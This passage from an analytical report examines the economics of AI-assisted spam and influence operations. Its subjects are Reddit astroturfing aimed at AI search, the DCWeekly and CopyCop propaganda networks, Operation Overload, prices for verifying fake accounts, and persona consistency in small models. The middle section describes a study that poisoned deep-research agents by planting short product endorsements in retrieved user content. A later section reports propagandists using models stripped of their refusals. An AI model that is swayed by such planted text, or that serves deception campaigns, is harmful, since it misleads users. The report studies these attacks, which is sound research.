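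Companies will pay a lot for these mentions. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions. At the starting price, a mention costs between $25 and $71. In 2011, the asking price for placing a forum link was about $0.50, though that service was not quite the same. At the agency's prices, it makes almost no difference to the agency whether a comment costs forty cents or a hundredth of a cent to write. Most of the price must go to other things, such as staff, accounts, replacements for deleted posts, and profit.

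The clearest account of this from a targeted forum comes from r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental treatments with roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that the subreddit's moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in late May 2026. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for uses that regulators have not approved. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes a post in which the moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO". They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy AI use, so covert advertising was only part of the problem.

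One of the moderators later gave an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. An apparently ordinary user asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After other accounts had commented, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator deleted the thread and believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. As in most cases of this kind, that belief is based on the pattern of posting.

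The evidence is similar for a campaign promoting UI Bakery, a product for building companies' internal software. In *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered*, greenflux looked at the month's top posts mentioning the product and found that the five highest all came from similar accounts. Most were three to six months old. They had collected 500 to 2,000 karma, usually with cat pictures and British memes, before they posted about UI Bakery. Each post described a problem, mentioned a competitor and then presented UI Bakery as the solution.

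The posts look coordinated, but the evidence that a model wrote them is weaker. The blogger greenflux asked ChatGPT to analyse them. It found the same five-part structure in nearly all of them and called that too consistent to be a coincidence, but a human copywriter working from one brief could have produced it. The blogger does not accuse the company itself, because a contractor or a single employee could have run the campaign. Reddit had already banned some of the accounts, but enough posts remained for greenflux to judge that the campaign was working. No one measured whether AI tools recommended UI Bakery more often as a result.

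### How 13 words can change an answer

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how easily a planted comment could change what an AI tool recommends. They used STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, freely available research agents that turn a question into several web searches and write a report with citations from the results. All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, the model AkiraBot had used.

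The researchers gave each agent 176 questions in 11 groups. Each group contained different versions of one question, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription or where to find good Mexican food in Austin. An attacker can't know how someone will phrase a question or which searches the agent will run, but in at least 10 of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved at least one of the same pages of user-written content for two or more of the questions. More than half of the user-written pages came from Reddit.

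For each group, the researchers picked the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. They then had a model write about 13 words praising a nonexistent product or business, such as "For the best Mexican food near Austin, choose Sol Azteca for authentic cuisine." They considered it unethical to post this on the real Reddit, so their software intercepted the search results and added the sentence to the short extract that accompanies each link. Co-STORM's report then described Sol Azteca as highly recommended.

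| Agent | Runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the invented product | Share of reports naming it when the agent retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's summary emphasises the 38% to 51% range in the last column. Across all runs, the invented product appeared in 22% to 37% of the reports. Results varied greatly by subject. When STORM's input included the planted text, it always recommended an invented alternative to AAA roadside assistance but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency.

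The 13 words had an unusual advantage because they went straight into an extract only about 25 words long. In a long thread, a real comment of that length might never appear in the extract. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a harder version, adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per group. The invented product still appeared in 18% to 31% of the reports. A spammer whose comment appeared nearer the top of the thread might do better.

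It is less certain how well this would work outside the laboratory. The researchers did not test how long a planted comment would survive moderation. They also could not run the attack on commercial products, but they did count the sources those products cited. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites, while OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4% (3 out of 748). A comment that works on one company's tool may therefore have no effect on another's. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer models may be less likely to rely on a single recommendation.

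After moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind, the researchers ran another simulation with 460 questions adapted from such forums. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent supplement in 10% of its reports. In a separate test, the researchers stopped Co-STORM from using the main user-written sites, which blocks the attack on those sites. The average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider excluding these sites a real loss, because the score depends more on how well a report reads than on whether it includes ordinary people's experience.

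This kind of spam is attractive because a language model that reads one comment can turn it into a recommendation for everybody who asks a similar question. That raises the possible revenue in the spam profit rule without changing the cost of writing. Using a model to write the comment matters less, since anyone can write 13 words by hand.

### How much spam Reddit catches

On July 6, 2026, Reddit announced that its improved automated systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter. It also said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% from a year earlier, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) instead gives the drop as relative to the previous three months. The Verge reports that Reddit also claims to block 23 million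 views of spam a day.

*Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, an announcement by ailewu from Reddit's policy team, reported 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025. That is about 12 million a day, so the 25,000 would be roughly 0.2% of the total if activity stayed level. The true share would also include any spam the systems miss.

These figures count spam of every kind, including copied text and messages that people typed themselves, so they don't show how much of it language models wrote. The announcement discusses AI as a means of detecting spam. Reddit uses language models to find coordinated patterns that its older systems missed, and it attributes the growth in detected spam to these better tools rather than to a meaningful increase in spam. The estimated fall in exposure covers only spam that Reddit eventually recognises, so the figures would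 leave out a covert recommendation that nobody ever questioned.

Removal does not necessarily make the spam unprofitable either. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get into AI answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's Reddit posts within a day of their being posted, and that Reddit had since removed some of those posts. Ahmed's solution is to keep publishing regularly, so that a newer post is available when an older one disappears. Cheap generated text helps more with this regular posting than with a single post. It doesn't replace an account that Reddit has suspended, and Ahmed acknowledged that suspensions were becoming a greater risk.

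### The extra work for moderators

Volunteer moderators removed more than 52% of the posts and comments taken down from Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to Reddit's own figures, reported in The Star. Several moderators told The Verge how their job had changed.

Maya Adivi moderates r/SkincareAddiction, which has more than a million visitors a week. Its moderators used to look for overly enthusiastic reviews, links with tracking tags, and photographs taken from product listings. Now a suspicious thread may start with an open-ended question, such as how people keep track of their skincare routine, followed by a series of comments that mention skincare apps. In one thread about a spray, a user who admitted never having tried it recommended another brand's spray and gave its exact concentration. The comment looked harmless until other members read the account's history and found similar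 praise in unrelated threads. The moderators acted against the account and set a filter to hold any post naming the brand for review.

Brand filters have become a common response. On the weight-loss subreddit r/loseit, moderators keep a list of brands that they believe advertise covertly, and software filters posts that mention them. Dan, a moderator there, finds that advertisers are still recognisable because they use a product's full name and include favourable details, where an ordinary person might not even mention the brand. The filters take few resources to run and work equally well on human and machine text. They also filter posts by honest customers, and Adivi has become more suspicious of small brands in general, including ones that have done nothing wrong.

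Other communities have changed what people may discuss or who may take part. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, r/biohackers moved peptides and hormone therapy into weekly threads, as well as banning standalone posts, so moderators have fewer places to watch. Missing an advertisement there could have medical consequences. One moderator asked, in an interview quoted by TechSpot, "how do we prevent actual physical harm?" EMARKETER reports that a subreddit about business software banned promotional posts in June 2026. After moderators of the music subreddit r/indieheads found four accounts in a week that they believed secretly belonged to record labels, the subreddit began letting labels post under a verified identity, and dozens have signed up. The four suspected accounts may have been ordinary fan marketing, with no connection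 to AI search or machine-written text.

In April 2026, Reddit introduced a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways (PPC Land, *Reddit at 21*, 2026). The company told 404 Media that it would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them. Small independent forums have no such systems and often have only a few volunteers.

In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, one of these volunteers, aphyr, describes a case from July 2025. aphyr helps run a server for about 600 members of the queer leather community. It uses Mastodon, free software for small social networks that exchange posts with one another. New members have to write a sentence or two about themselves, and in almost six years this requirement had kept out all but a handful of spammers. Then an applicant called mrfr sent a few sentences that used the community's vocabulary and expressed its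 values. aphyr thought they sounded slightly like a language model, but some real applicants write the same way, so the account got in. A few hours later it posted an advertisement for a market research report on graphene batteries.

Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, including one with seven users, each time with a text that suited the community. aphyr strongly suspects that a model wrote the applications, because a person who looked at such small, closely moderated sites would have seen that they weren't worth the trouble. Automating the applications can make even a seven-user server worth trying. The campaign was otherwise careless. Its accounts used the same name and linked to the same website, which helped the servers' operators recognise it once they shared information.

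Other operators have had the same problem. fediversereport, an account that covers these networks, wrote that AI bots were "overwhelming" the application process. An application of this length costs about $0.0001 to write with a cheap model at late 2026 prices. If a moderator's time is worth $15 an hour, one minute of reading costs $0.25, about 2,500 times as much, and the moderator may still misjudge the application.

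In *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, a discussion on the support site for the forum software Discourse, however, one operator wrote that the spam was very low quality and that it was often easy to tell when a machine had written something. This operator deleted most of it and also stopped members from using AI, because readers lose trust in a forum when they suspect its posts are machine-written. The two accounts are compatible, because a long post gives a moderator more to judge than a three-sentence application, and an operator who finds most spam obvious can't count the spam that seemed genuine.

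Some forums have made joining more expensive. Tim Bray, replying to aphyr, said that the Mastodon server CoSocial.ca charges members $50 a year, and doubted that any existing spam business could survive the fee. Under the assumptions above, AkiraBot cost about 1.3 cents per site to run, so a $50 fee would raise the cost per site almost 4,000-fold. Another commenter recalled a forum with more than 100,000 members that drastically reduced spam by refusing applicants with free email addresses.

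Such barriers also keep out people who can't pay or don't want to identify themselves. aphyr considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person, but worried that this would exclude those who are closeted, isolated or at risk from their governments, who may need the forum most. aphyr expects forums like this one to eventually become impossible to run, perhaps within five or ten years.

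## Propaganda websites before and after they adopted AI

Propaganda websites provide better evidence of a language model's effect than the spam campaigns, whose records don't show how much the same operators could have posted without one. News sites date everything they publish, so researchers can compare articles from before and after the operators started using a model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet.

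### From copying to rewriting

DCWeekly was a website built to make invented stories look like news. Its operators used an off-the-shelf template, made up a staff of journalists, and regularly published ordinary articles alongside the false ones. They planted more than a dozen false stories through the site. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site in December 2023.

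Until that September, the operators had copied the ordinary articles word for word, often changing only the source's name to their own. Most came from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September, searching for a sentence from a new article no longer turned up an original. Each new article still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story that another outlet, usually Fox News or a Russian state outlet, had published that day. One article from the first day included the sentence "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model."

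Wack and colleagues dated the switch from the change in wording and from this leftover sentence. Elsewhere in the paper they say heavy use of AI began on or near 23 September, but the three-day difference matters little in a comparison covering eight months.

Other leftover notes reveal some of the instructions. According to one, the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and showed Democrats in a negative light. Another referred to a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government. The model also scored possible source articles for importance, such as a Fox News story about alleged abuses by the US tax authority, which it gave 75. The operators, or their software, presumably used these scores to decide which articles to rewrite.

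### How the output changed

Wack and colleagues downloaded an almost complete record of the site before its exposure, and analysed the 22,889 articles posted from April to November 2023. In their main comparison, the operators published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as before it. The researchers left out a slump in the two months before the switch so as not to exaggerate the increase. This ratio and the total imply roughly 65 to 80 articles a day before the switch and 160 to 195 after it, depending on how far output fell during the slump.

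They also argue that the site covered a wider range of topics. To measure this, they used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. If pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i, the article's entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero, and one that mixes several topics has a higher entropy. With 28 topics, the average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from 1.3 equally important topics per article to 1.6.

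This measure doesn't fit the claim very well because it describes the mix of subjects within each article, not the variety across the whole site. A site could publish one article on each of 28 subjects and still have an average entropy of zero. The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the operators depended on a few hyperpartisan sites that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could have the model add the slant to a mainstream article or translate a Russian article.

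The emphasis of the articles also changed between June and October 2023. A second model scored articles from both months from 0 to 1 on whether they matched a given description. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for mentioning guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for mentioning crime, and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which explains some of this, but guns and crime still increased after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted more crime stories or whether the scoring system happened to favour them.

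### Whether readers noticed a difference

To check whether producing more articles had made them worse, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults on Prolific, a survey platform. They kept the answers of 880 people after dropping 12 who had rushed or failed an attention check. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

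Articles from before and after the switch to AI both substantially increased agreement with their claims. The earlier, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513). The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures is about 0.07 wide, so a difference of more than about 5% of the scale is unlikely in either direction. The switch also did not make participants less willing to share the articles.

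People at real outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit wrote the copied articles. The survey therefore shows that a cheap model from 2023 could rewrite the news about as persuasively as experienced partisan writers, at least on one subject and for people paid to read the result. It doesn't compare the model with the low-paid staff who write comments for a troll farm. Other experiments have tested persuasion more directly.

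Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of several influence operations that used AI, judged that the operations had become faster and larger but that their content was low quality. Such content may still persuade someone who reads a single article in a survey, but a visitor who browses the site may find notes from the model and stop trusting it.

### Whether the model caused the growth

Wack and colleagues studied one site that switched once from copying to using AI, and they had no similar site that kept copying to compare it with. They acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

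The researchers tested the increase with a regression discontinuity, which fits one trend to the weeks before a cutoff and another to the weeks after it, then measures the jump between them. This method is most convincing when nobody involved chose the cutoff. Here the operators chose it, and they may have adopted AI because they had already decided to expand. The summer slump also makes the jump hard to interpret, since output may have fallen because the operators were busy building the new system. The war in Gaza then gave every news site more to publish for most of the ten weeks after the switch.

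Cheaper writing can't explain why the operators published more, because copying an article already cost next to nothing. Even at the 2023 price of GPT-4, a more expensive model than GPT-3, reading and rewriting 175 articles of 500 words would have cost only about $10.50 a day, but that is still more than the cost of copying and pasting them.

Two explanations are more likely. One is that the model gave the operators more material, because they could now use articles that had the wrong slant or were in Russian. The other is that they automated the whole process in the same upgrade, including finding and posting articles. A program that only copied articles could also have increased output. The new production system probably caused much of the growth, but the study can't show how much of that was due to the model.

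### Operation Overload's images and videos

Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, is a pro-Russian campaign that has impersonated news organisations since 2023. Its operators post fake reports on social media and then email journalists and fact-checkers to ask whether the reports are true. They hope a real outlet will publish the material, even labelled as fake, and the requests also waste fact-checkers' time.

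Researchers at Reset Tech, a nonprofit, and Check First, a Finnish software company, reported a "content explosion" in the campaign and attributed it to free online consumer AI tools, according to Gilbert in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The table gives their counts of unique pieces of content. The last row is the difference between the first two, and the last column allows for the different lengths of the periods, since September to May could be eight or nine months.

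| Content | July 2023 to June 2024 | September 2024 to May 2025 | Monthly rate, second period compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces | 230 | 587 | 3.4 to 3.8 times |
| Videos | 150 | 367 | 3.3 to 3.7 times |
| Images, QR codes and fake websites | 80 | 220 | 3.7 to 4.1 times |

Videos made up about 60% of the increase. Most of the later videos used AI, for example to clone a voice. In one, the operators took footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a French university researcher, talking about a science prize and replaced the audio so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD. The researchers also used software to trace several fake photographs of rioting migrants to the image generator Flux AI, with an estimated 99% likelihood of a match.

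Language models made a much smaller measurable contribution. The fake websites may contain machine-written text, but the researchers did not count it separately, and they concluded that AI had not written the emails. Overload is therefore evidence about the cost of making video and images. A convincing fake news clip used to require an editor and a voice actor, so AI could save Overload a lot of work that it could not have saved DCWeekly.

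The number of emails seems to have increased enormously, but the counts differ. Gilbert reports that the operators sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients after September 2024. *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst's summary of its own research, says the researchers collected over 700 targeted emails in that time. Since 700 times 240 is 168,000, the larger number probably assumes that every recipient got every email. Sending the same email to 240 addresses takes no more writing than sending it to one.

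For the campaign's first phase, EU DisinfoLab mentions just over 200 collected emails, from more than 20 media organisations. The operators were already contacting many people by then. Recorded Future (2024) cites a count of more than 800 organisations targeted since at least August 2023. The increase from 200 to 700 collected emails could mean that the operators wrote more of them, that more recipients passed them on, or both. It also casts some doubt on the table, because the emails linked to the fakes, and researchers with three times as many emails would expect to find more fakes.

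Debunk.org, which was on the mailing list, studied the 339 emails it had received. In *AI-powered propaganda*, it reported that more than 80% of the visual material was disinformation and that more than half was altered or AI-generated. Altered images need much less AI than generated ones, since people could paste a broadcaster's logo onto a picture long before 2022.

Impersonation of news outlets has continued to grow. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), citing a count by the tracking company NewsGuard, reports that three Kremlin-linked campaigns published at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gives an increase of 850% over the last year in its title. Some of the fakes used cloned voices, but the totals include all fakes, however they were made.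 More fakes have not necessarily meant more influence. ISD's study of about 300 of one campaign's accounts in the second quarter of 2025 is titled *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*.

### CopyCop's growing network

Within months of being exposed, the people behind DCWeekly had set up several similar sites that claimed to be local American newspapers. These were an early part of CopyCop, the network whose articles Icard and colleagues studied. Recorded Future (2024), a security company's first report on CopyCop, found strong technical links to DCWeekly, so CopyCop is a continuation of the same operation and not a second, independent test of how AI affects output.

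Researchers believe that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU) and a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* counted 167 sites in Dougan's network in 2024. Before the German election of February 2025, gnidaproject's *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* reported at least 95 German-language sites. Most carried the same material, which a model had rewritten for each site.

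CopyCop's operators created more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). At least 141 of them posed as French news outlets. The operators had also begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. With a language model, they don't have to find writers who know these languages.

The number of sites is a poor guide to how much propaganda people read, because the operators barely use many of them. On a single day in January 2025, the operators registered 35 sites aimed at Americans. By the time of the report, only six had carried one of the network's invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators keep such sites in reserve until they need one for a story. A site with months of articles looks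 more established than an empty one, and rewritten text makes it cheap to maintain dozens of them.

The operators have also changed models. DCWeekly's articles apparently came from OpenAI's hosted model, but the later network very likely uses versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that other developers had altered to remove its refusals. The evidence includes a program visible in a television interview with Dougan, a login page on a server linked to him, and an article containing model output that listed January 2023 as the knowledge cutoff. Dougan complained at a Moscow round table in January 2025 that Western models were biased against Russian news, and described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to train a model on.

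Running their own models protects the operators from a ban, and they avoided foreign web-hosting companies for a similar reason, according to US Treasury officials cited by ScienceBlog. But the altered models are small and probably follow instructions less reliably than the originals, which would lower the usable rate in the cost formula. Recorded Future found articles containing model output that requested clearer instructions or said the model could not visit websites. In June 2025, a note about the rewriting even appeared at the end of a supposed exclusive about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine, one of the invented stories the network exists to spread.

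In two years, the operators had expanded from one American site to hundreds of sites in several languages, but Recorded Future said in 2025 that their methods were broadly unchanged. They still relied on fake whistleblowers, forged documents and friendly influencers to get attention. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, was still active in 2026 and targeted German state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

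### What happened to the labour

A model can let the same people publish more, or let fewer people publish the same amount. Researchers can't tell which happened at DCWeekly, CopyCop or Overload because they don't know how many people worked on each campaign before and after it adopted AI.

Messages, documents and other files from Dougan's computers, which hackers published in November 2026, give some idea of how CopyCop works. They include a simulation of a program that Dougan wrote to spread articles in bulk with the help of AI, according to Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*. Dougan belongs to a team that meets every few weeks at the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The journalists checked samples of the data, which their source described as incomplete, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in it.

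Hock describes leaked messages from 2022 and 2023 in which an associate, whom earlier reports place in a GRU unit, regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for running the fake websites. Bloomberg, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reported that the same unit paid for the network's servers and AI video tools, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. Yet Lyndell (2026) concludes from the messages in *Johnny on the spot* that Dougan received "virtually no money" for years of work. Both accounts can be true if the payments mainly covered servers and domains.

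This suggests that one poorly paid programmer, or a few, can keep hundreds of sites supplied with text. The whole campaign may need more people. Recorded Future believes staff at the think tank prepare most of the invented stories, and influencers then have to spread them. If AI made the ordinary articles almost effortless, the team may have spent more time on these other jobs, but there is no record of anyone's hours.

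The evidence suggests that DCWeekly increased its output, quite possibly with a team of about the same size, but not that the team shrank. The operators had been copying articles, so they had no writers to dismiss. At the $3.00 an article that freelancers asked in 2011, rewriting 175 articles a day by hand would have cost $525 a day, or more than $190,000 a year. The model's work might have been worth that much on the open market, but the operators had never paid for such work, so they did not save that money. Researchers who studied Overload showed that its output grew, but did not find out how many people produced it.

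A saving in wages could only appear at an operation that already employed people to write, as the Internet Research Agency did.

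## Fake accounts and the personas that run on them

An operator who can generate text almost for free still needs accounts to post it from. Most online platforms send a code by text message to anyone who registers, to check that a real person with a phone is opening the account. Sellers get around this check by running SIM farms, which are banks of hundreds or thousands of SIM cards, or by renting virtual phone numbers. They charge customers to receive a single code on one of these numbers.

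*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first systematic measure of this market, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The index tracks the daily price of an account verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

### What a verified account costs

According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They then picked vendors that published both prices and stock, and whose verifications seemed similar in quality to the rest. A script collects the price and the number of verifications available for each combination of country and platform. The index averages these prices, giving more weight to prices with more stock available.

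In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The lowest worldwide averages by platform were $0.08 for Meta (apparently Facebook, since Instagram is listed separately), $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. Telegram averaged $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02. Freelancers were already selling accounts for a few cents in 2011, so the price of an account has not collapsed the way the price of text has.

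Average prices hide large differences between platforms. A US phone number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X in December 2025, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*. Weighting the average by stock may also make numbers look cheaper than they are, because those that work badly could sit unsold and pull the average down.

When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large provider and more than 90% with numbers from another. Dek attributes much of the gap to the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms can often recognise and block them, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If both providers charged the same list price per number, a working account would cost more than four times as much with the first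 provider as with the second.

The researchers also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They suggest that propagandists need local numbers on the two messaging apps because other users can see an account's phone number, and therefore its country. Most readers wouldn't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

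Extra demand from propagandists would produce this pattern, but so would demand from fraudsters or ordinary campaign staff, or stricter checks by the apps before a vote. The rise is also small in money terms, since 15% of the average WhatsApp price is 15 cents.

### The account cost of a post

Suppose an operator buys N verifications at a price of a each. If a share s of them produce working accounts, and each working account makes k posts before the platform removes it, the operator gets N × s × k posts for N × a dollars. The account cost of each post is therefore

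a / (s × k).

With a = $0.10, s = 0.5 and k = 20, the account costs $0.10 / 10 = $0.01 per post. An unreviewed post from a cheap model costs about $0.00007 to write, so the account costs over 140 times as much as the text. If a person checks the text, the writing costs about $0.107, and the account adds less than a tenth to that cost.

The number of posts per account matters as much as the price, as the table shows.

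| Case | Price, a | Share that work, s | Posts per account, k | Account cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $0.10 | 0.5 | 20 | $0.01 |
| Removal after the first post | $0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | $0.20 |
| Five posts per account | $0.10 | 0.5 | 5 | $0.04 |
| 190 posts per account | $0.10 | 0.5 | 190 | $0.001 |
| Average WhatsApp price | $1.02 | 0.5 | 20 | $0.10 |
| Average Australian price | $3.24 | 0.5 | 20 | $0.32 |
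| Average Japanese price | $4.93 | 0.5 | 20 | $0.49 |

The Brexit network made five posts per account. At the prices in the worked example, its 13,000 accounts would cost $2,600 today, and machine-written text for all their posts would cost less than $5. An account would have to make almost 2,900 posts before its unreviewed text cost as much as the account itself.

An operator's costs therefore rise far more when a platform removes accounts sooner than when a model provider raises its prices. In the example, cutting k from 20 to 5 adds three cents to the cost of each post, while making the text ten times as expensive adds less than a tenth of a cent.

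### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the phone check. A new account is not worth much on many sites, because forums may limit what it can post and readers may distrust it. Older accounts cost more because somebody has had to maintain or steal them. The accounts that promoted UI Bakery on Reddit had collected karma for months beforehand.

Operators also pay for network access through proxies, which were the largest running cost in the estimate for AkiraBot. Dek points out that some platforms ban an internet address after a failed registration, so an operator who buys a cheap phone number that doesn't work loses the use of that address on the platform as well as the money spent on the number.

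An account with no followers has few readers unless it replies under other people's posts, but fake popularity is cheap. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. That is about five cents per comment, which had to cover the account, the text, the posting and the seller's profit. Free text would therefore have saved a buyer less than five cents per comment.

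One way to include these costs is to add an amount c for preparing each working account, which gives

(a/s + c) / k.

If an operator spends an extra $2 to give an account some age and followers, and the account makes 20 posts, the account cost rises from $0.01 to $0.11 a post, about the same as the cost of reviewed text. The $2 is only an illustration, but even a little preparation can cost more than the phone check.

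### Raising the price through SIM cards

Dek and colleagues think fake accounts can be restricted through phone numbers, because almost every fake account needs one. They attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID to buy one. If every country had Japan's average price, the accounts in the example would cost $0.49 a post, more than the $0.40 it costs to have a person write the post.

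The comparison between countries doesn't show how much each cause contributes to the difference. Sellers can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so each account carries only a small share of the card's price. In October 2025 police shut down a service in Latvia that offered numbers from more than 80 countries. The Latvian State Police estimate that its customers had created about 50 million accounts. CyberScoop reports that officers seized 40,000 active SIM cards, which works out at 1,250 accounts per card. The true figure must be lower if the service had replaced its cards over time. But even at 100 accounts per card, a $10 increase in the price of a card would add only ten cents to the cost of each account. Identity checks may have more effect than card prices, because they limit how many cards a seller can get.

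The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, bans SIM farms, defined as devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn. Jackson (2026) reports in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* that the ban was in force by early November. According to the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*, the maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine, with exceptions for people who have a good reason or have made adequate checks.

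Fraud was the main reason for the law, but an official at the National Crime Agency also said that SIM farms let criminals "create huge numbers of fake online accounts" (quoted in Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*). If the ban works, the British price in the Cambridge index should rise from around $0.10 while prices elsewhere stay level, but it is too early to tell.

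A national rule has limited reach. After Russia banned third-party registrations, vendors stopped selling verifications for Russian numbers by September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. An operator can argue about British politics on X from an account registered with a number from whichever country is cheapest. A British ban should have the most effect on WhatsApp and Telegram, where a foreign number looks out of place. A ban on SIM farms also wouldn't affect the services described in Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones*, which used malware on ordinary people's phones to receive verification codes.

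### What a model adds to an account

Older bots followed a script. They could repost, follow other accounts and repeat slogans, but they could not hold a conversation, and a person had to write anything original. A language model can invent a biography for an account, write replies that fit the discussion, and phrase the same opinion differently each time.

To keep a persona consistent, the operator writes a short description of it, which the software includes in every prompt along with the message to answer, so the model doesn't have to store anything between requests. A persona that refers back to its own earlier conversations needs a longer prompt, which costs more. Including 20,000 tokens of history before each reply would cost about $0.002 with GPT-6 Luna, nearly 30 times as much as the simple post. If an account lasts for hundreds of posts, the text could then cost more than the phone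 check did.

Olejnik tested how well small models keep to a persona. Each of the eight personas had a political position, a style, a tone and an instruction to agree or disagree. Four models that can run on ordinary hardware wrote replies to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue with them. Each model answered the original post in one condition and another user's winning argument in the other. The models wrote 11,520 replies in all and never refused.

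Another run of a small model scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how well its style, tone and political position matched the persona. Median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3. The scores depended more on the persona than on the model. Sarcastic and condescending personas scored about half a point lower when the scoring model could see the discussion as well, so these voices seem harder to fit to a real conversation.

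Arguing made the personas more extreme. Among replies by far-left and far-right personas, 42% to 64% met the study's definition of extreme content when the models answered the original post, compared with 69% to 85% when they answered a counter-argument. This might be a drawback for an operator who wants a moderate, believable persona.

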